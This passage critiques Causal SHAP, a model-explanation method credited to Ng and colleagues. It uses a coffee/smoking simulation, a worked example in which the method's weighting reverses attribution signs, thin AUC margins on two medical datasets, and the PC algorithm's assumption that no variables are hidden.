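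$$\gamma_i = \frac{|W_i|}{\sum_j |W_j|} \qquad \phi^{n}_i = \gamma_i\,\phi_i \cdot \frac{f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{\sum_j \gamma_j\,\phi_j}$$

In one simulation, smoking and stress cause lung cancer and also make people drink coffee, and coffee has no effect on cancer. Kernel SHAP gave coffee an average value of 1.95, while Causal SHAP gave it zero because the causal diagram has no path from coffee to cancer. Zero is the correct causal effect, but it would mislead an auditor about what the model relies on if the model used coffee, as the Kernel SHAP result suggests it did.

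The weights cause a further problem even when the diagram is correct, because Shapley values already reflect the strength of each effect and the method counts it again. Suppose an outcome is 2X₁ + X₂, where the two features are independent, and the model has learned this exactly. For a patient one unit above average on X₁ and three below on X₂, the correct values are +2 and −3. The weights are 2/3 and 1/3, which turn these into 4/3 and −1, with a sum of 1/3. The prediction is 1 below average, so the method multiplies both values by −3 so that they sum to −1, and reports −4 and +3. Both signs are now reversed, so X₁ appears to have lowered this patient's risk when it raised it.

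Ng and colleagues report that Causal SHAP outperformed five other versions of SHAP on two medical datasets, but by tiny margins. For irritable bowel syndrome, it scored an AUC of 0.8594 and the conditional version scored 0.8589, while each score varied by more than 0.02 between runs. The test also shows only which features help prediction, not which ones are causes, because it adds features in order of importance and measures how well the model predicts.

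The PC algorithm assumes that no hidden variable influences the data, and Ng and colleagues leave the case of hidden variables for future work. The assumption holds in their coffee simulation because they recorded both causes. If the data did not include smoking, coffee and cancer would stay associated even among people with equal stress. The algorithm would keep the link between them, and coffee would very likely get credit for cancers that smoking caused.
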